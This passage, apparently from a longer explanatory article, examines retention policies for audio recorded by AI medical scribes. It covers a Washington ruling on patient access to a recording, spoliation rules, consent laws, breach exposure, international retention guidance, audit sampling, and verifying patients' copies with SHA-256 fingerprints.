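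On August 7, 2026, the court ruled that the recording fell under the last of these exceptions, the American Medical Association reports. The court took the ordinary meaning of "administrative purpose" to be "for the internal operation or use of an institution." Doctors and the clinic used the recording to help with the time-consuming task of writing up the visit, which the court considered an internal use. The clinic therefore did not have to give Raphael the recording.

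The American Medical Association had joined Washington's medical and hospital associations in a brief supporting the clinic. The groups compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, which doctors have long used to prepare a chart without making them part of it. They argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment and guides the patient's care. A ruling for Raphael, they said, would have given patients access to a new kind of temporary material that "does not contain a practitioner's professional judgment."

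The comparison of recordings to dictation and handwritten notes fits how doctors work, since all of these aids help produce a note and then lose their purpose. It fits their contents less well, because dictation and handwritten notes are the doctor's account of the visit, whereas a recording contains the patient's side of the conversation and the doctor's exact words. The lack of professional judgment in a raw recording is a reason not to treat a patient from it, but it makes the recording more useful to someone who doubts the doctor's account.

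Another judge could also reach a different result because of the word "solely" in the statute. The clinic made the recording to produce a note, and other clinicians use that note to treat the patient. If a doctor replayed the audio to confirm a dose before prescribing, or a vendor used it to improve a product, it would be harder to call the purpose solely administrative.

The ruling is one trial court's reading of a statute on patients' access to their information. It does not bind other courts or decide whether a malpractice plaintiff can obtain a recording. The associations also argued that such aids should be protected from discovery, but the exception the court applied covers requests from patients. Washington law sets a separate procedure for lawyers seeking health care information in litigation. They must give at least 14 days' notice, and the provider must then respond unless a court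 issues a protective order.

The same law requires providers to keep existing health care information while a patient's request for it is pending. If a recording counts as health care information, a patient who asks for it before the deletion date may be able to delay its deletion, even if the provider later refuses to hand it over.

### When routine deletion becomes destruction of evidence

Clinics can generally delete recordings on a regular schedule, but they must stop once they reasonably expect a lawsuit in which the recordings would be relevant. Lawyers call the instruction to stop deleting a litigation hold, and the loss or destruction of relevant evidence spoliation. ProAssurance's *Spoliation of Evidence* (2025) warns doctors that spoliation can be negligent as well as deliberate.

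Two cases from outside medicine show why the timing of deletion matters. In one, a university automatically deleted a Zoom recording under its standard policy months before it learned of the plaintiff's lawsuit. The court refused to impose sanctions, according to HaystackID's *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings*. In the other, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, a hedge fund's head trader admitted that his iPhone deleted texts after 30 days and that he never changed the setting, even after he received a litigation hold. Unlike the university, he had a duty to stop the automatic deletion.

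In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. A judge can act under the rule only if a party had a duty to preserve the evidence, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and no one can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the lawyers tell the jury about the missing recording. The harshest penalties, including an instruction that the jury assume the recording was unfavorable, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. State courts have their own rules, and some punish carelessness more severely.

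Suppose the arthritis patient's clinic uses a scribe whose vendor deletes audio after 30 days.

| What happens | The clinic's likely position |
|---|---|
| Her lawyer writes on day 12 | It must tell the vendor to keep the audio |
| She bleeds badly on day 5, and the doctor reports a possible prescribing error | It should probably keep the audio, though nobody has complained |
| Her lawyer writes on day 12, and the vendor deletes the audio on day 30 | It risks sanctions, especially if it ignored a reminder |
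| Her first complaint arrives eight months later | It has no audio to keep, and sanctions are unlikely |

A clinic cannot avoid its duty to preserve a recording just because the vendor stores it, since parties generally have to preserve evidence they have a right to obtain. NJBIZ's *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks* gives similar advice about business meeting software, much of which deletes recordings after 30 to 90 days. Organizations need to know how to suspend automatic deletion before a dispute begins.

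Whether a court imposes sanctions for a missing recording can depend on whether another copy exists. National Law Review describes a case in which the court refused sanctions over a missing unedited podcast recording because the party seeking them had not shown that the file was beyond recovery, and the podcaster might still have had it. In a medical case, both sides would have to ask whether the vendor or the patient's phone still held a recording of the visit.

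A hospital that deletes recordings because it fears lawsuits in general is not usually hiding evidence from a particular patient. Byrne recommends a clear deletion policy for this reason, provided the practice follows it consistently. It would be hard to believe that a clinic was acting only on a general fear of lawsuits if it kept recordings favorable to its doctors and deleted the rest, or if it shortened its retention period the week after a serious injury.

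### Consent and candor

Federal law allows a recording if one participant consents, so in most states a doctor can legally record a visit without asking the patient. IPCSG, a patient group's blog, lists 11 states that require everyone's consent, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington. Such lists vary because some statutes are unclear or treat phone calls and in-person conversations differently.

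In California, CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) recommends that clinicians explain the scribe in plain language, ask the patient and anyone else present for verbal consent, document the answer, and stop recording immediately if someone withdraws consent. CTRC considers written consent unnecessary when a clinic uses the scribe solely to support documentation for treatment or health care operations. A clinic that kept the audio for years of research would be using it for another purpose, so it could not safely assume that verbal consent was enough. Byrne advises practices to ask for consent at every visit and also to use a detailed written form that covers what the system preserves and when it deletes it.

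England has a lower threshold for consent. According to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026), NHS England considers implied consent appropriate, so staff do not need to ask each patient for explicit permission to use a scribe. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* suggests informing patients through posters, waiting room screens, websites and leaflets. A patient who misses these notices may not realize a recording exists, and so would not think to ask for it before it is deleted.

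American lawsuits over consent have continued. In their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the Sutter and MemorialCare plaintiffs object to the defendants recording confidential conversations and sending them to outside systems for processing. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a new case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Alston & Bird cautions that a vendor arrangement can comply with HIPAA and still violate state recording laws, and advises providers to check whether spouses and caretakers also know about the recording.

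These lawsuits are a reason to ask permission before recording, but they are less relevant to how long to keep the file. A clinic that recorded a patient unlawfully might still be liable even if it deleted the audio that evening. Storing the audio longer does mean that the clinic has more to explain and the patient has more to agree to.

Keeping the audio may also affect what patients are willing to say. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that patients and practitioners have privacy concerns about recorded mental health visits. If the arthritis patient hides her drinking because she fears that a recording could surface in a custody dispute, her doctor may prescribe methotrexate without knowing about a risk to her liver. The note would then match the audio, but both would be misleading. It is unclear how many patients would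 hold back, or whether a promise to delete the audio in 30 days would reassure them.

Doctors have traditionally protected patients from some of this exposure by leaving asides out of the chart. A full recording includes them, along with remarks about relatives and friends who never agreed to be included. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* urges developers to consider how both the note and the transcript handle these third parties. *Beyond human ears* adds that patients who share information to get treatment may not expect a company to build commercial products from it, and that such use could damage trust, especially in communities that medicine has exploited in the past.

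### Storage is cheap, but breaches are not

The cost of storage is not a good reason to delete audio. Compressed speech is easy to understand at 32 kilobits a second. At that rate, a recording of a 15-minute visit takes up 3.6 megabytes, about as much as a photo from a phone.

A practice with 100 clinicians who each see 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has 500,000 visits a year. Recordings of all of them would fill 1.8 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, a year of audio would cost about $36 a month to keep. Backups and faster storage might multiply that several times, but it still wouldn't be a large expense for a practice that size.

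Security, staff time and legal work cost much more. Somebody has to control access to the recordings, answer requests for them and search them when a dispute arises. The law firm Troutman notes that keeping too much data can drastically increase the cost of discovery and may conflict with laws that require companies to limit the personal information they hold.

The damage from a breach also grows with the retention period. If the practice deleted each recording after a day, a thief who copied the whole archive would get recordings of about 2,000 visits. A 30-day schedule would expose about 41,000, and a three-year schedule 1.5 million. Patients cannot change their voices the way they would change a stolen password, and they cannot make what they told a psychiatrist private again.

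### How long organizations keep recordings

Published guidance on both sides of the Atlantic favors short retention. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, NHS England expects organizations to delete audio and transcripts once a clinician has verified the summary, unless they have a clear justification for keeping them. Monitoring the scribe's performance is one such justification, so English hospitals are explicitly allowed to keep recordings for audits.

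In Canada, BLG finds that regulators in all three provinces want recordings and full transcripts kept only in exceptional cases. The regulators consider these records high-risk because they involve voice biometrics, may capture other information by accident, and could cause harm if breached. The Ontario Medical Association's *AI scribe guidance tips* advises doctors to require that vendors keep recordings and transcripts no longer than the service needs, and never more than 30 days.

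American retention periods are similar, but the main reason for them is different. Goodman and Morgan describe transcripts that are deleted once the note is final, and Byrne recommends deleting audio at the same point. According to Glacis, Sharp's vendor allegedly kept audio for about 30 days. Canadian and English authorities stress patients' privacy, while American hospitals and insurers worry mostly about how patients' lawyers could use the files.

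Keeping the audio for thirty days gives a patient time to read her note on the portal, notice a false statement and ask someone to check it against the recording, but it is far too short for most lawsuits. Injured patients generally have two years to sue in Ontario and three in England, usually counted from when they knew or should have known about the injury. American deadlines vary by state but are also normally measured in years.

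### Fixed terms, samples and patients' copies

A clinic can choose a policy between deleting all audio when the note is signed and keeping all of it for years. The options below are for the same practice, which has 500,000 visits a year.

| Policy | Recordings the practice holds | Can it measure its error rate? | Is the audio available for a lawsuit 18 months later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete after 30 days | About 41,000 | Yes, if auditors work quickly | Only if someone acted in time |
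| Delete after three years | 1.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a random 1 percent for two years | About 10,000 | Yes | For about 1 visit in 100 |
| Give patients the only lasting copy | Almost none | Only if enough patients share theirs | If the patient kept it |

A random sample is the most efficient way to find out how often a scribe and its users make mistakes. One percent of visits comes to 50 notes per clinician per year. If 6.3 percent of a clinician's notes contained an error, an audit of 50 would nearly always find at least one. Across the practice, an audit of 1,000 notes would estimate a 6.3 percent error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

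The software should choose which recordings to sample at random, after the clinician signs each note. If clinicians knew in advance which visits an auditor would check, they might review those notes more carefully and make the practice look better than it is. The clinic would therefore have to keep every recording at least until the clinician signed. However, a sample is nearly useless to an individual patient, because the clinic would have deleted the audio of 99 visits in 100.

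Fixed terms work better for individual disputes. A clinic could keep all audio for 30 days and extend the period automatically when a patient questions the note, suffers a serious complication or asks for the recording. This would catch many errors that patients notice early and require a much smaller archive than a three-year term. It would not help patients like the 78-year-old in Hirschtick's case, whose false history of a blood clot caused trouble only after nearly a decade.

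Patients' own copies could last that long. A 3.6-megabyte file is small enough to send through a patient portal, and the clinic could then delete its copy. Patients who record visits on their phones already have something similar. In *Behind clinic doors*, Regan, Pyle and colleagues (2026) note that some states let patients record without the doctor's permission, that doctors may not know their state's rules, and that many institutions may have no official policy. Goodman and Morgan argue that as more patients record their visits, a hospital that deletes its own transcript may have nothing to compare with the patient's version.

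Giving patients the only copy has drawbacks. Some will lose the file or have no safe place to keep it, and an abusive partner might demand to hear it. A patient could also delete a recording that supports the doctor or play a jury only the part that helps the patient. Before deleting its own copy, the clinic would therefore want a way to detect changes to the patient's.

### What a cryptographic fingerprint can prove

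A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte code from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the recording produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Fingerprints for all 500,000 of the practice's recordings would take up only 16 megabytes.

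The clinic would calculate the fingerprint when the visit ended, store it in the EHR with the date, and give the patient the audio. If the patient produced the file two years later, an expert could recalculate its fingerprint. A match would show that the file was identical to the one the clinic had at the end of the visit. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify this kind of match in writing, so the expert might not have to testify about it.

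The fingerprint has to be computed from the exact file the patient receives. If a phone app converts the recording to another format, the fingerprints will not match even though the conversation sounds the same. Someone also has to protect the stored fingerprint, because a clinic employee who could replace both the audio and its fingerprint could make an edited recording look original. Sending the fingerprint to an independent timestamping service on the day of the visit would make that much harder.

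A matching fingerprint does not show that the recording was complete. If the doctor started recording five minutes late, the fingerprint would still match, even though the first five minutes were missing. If the clinic and the patient have both deleted the audio, the remaining fingerprint can show that a recording once existed, but nobody can recover the conversation from it.
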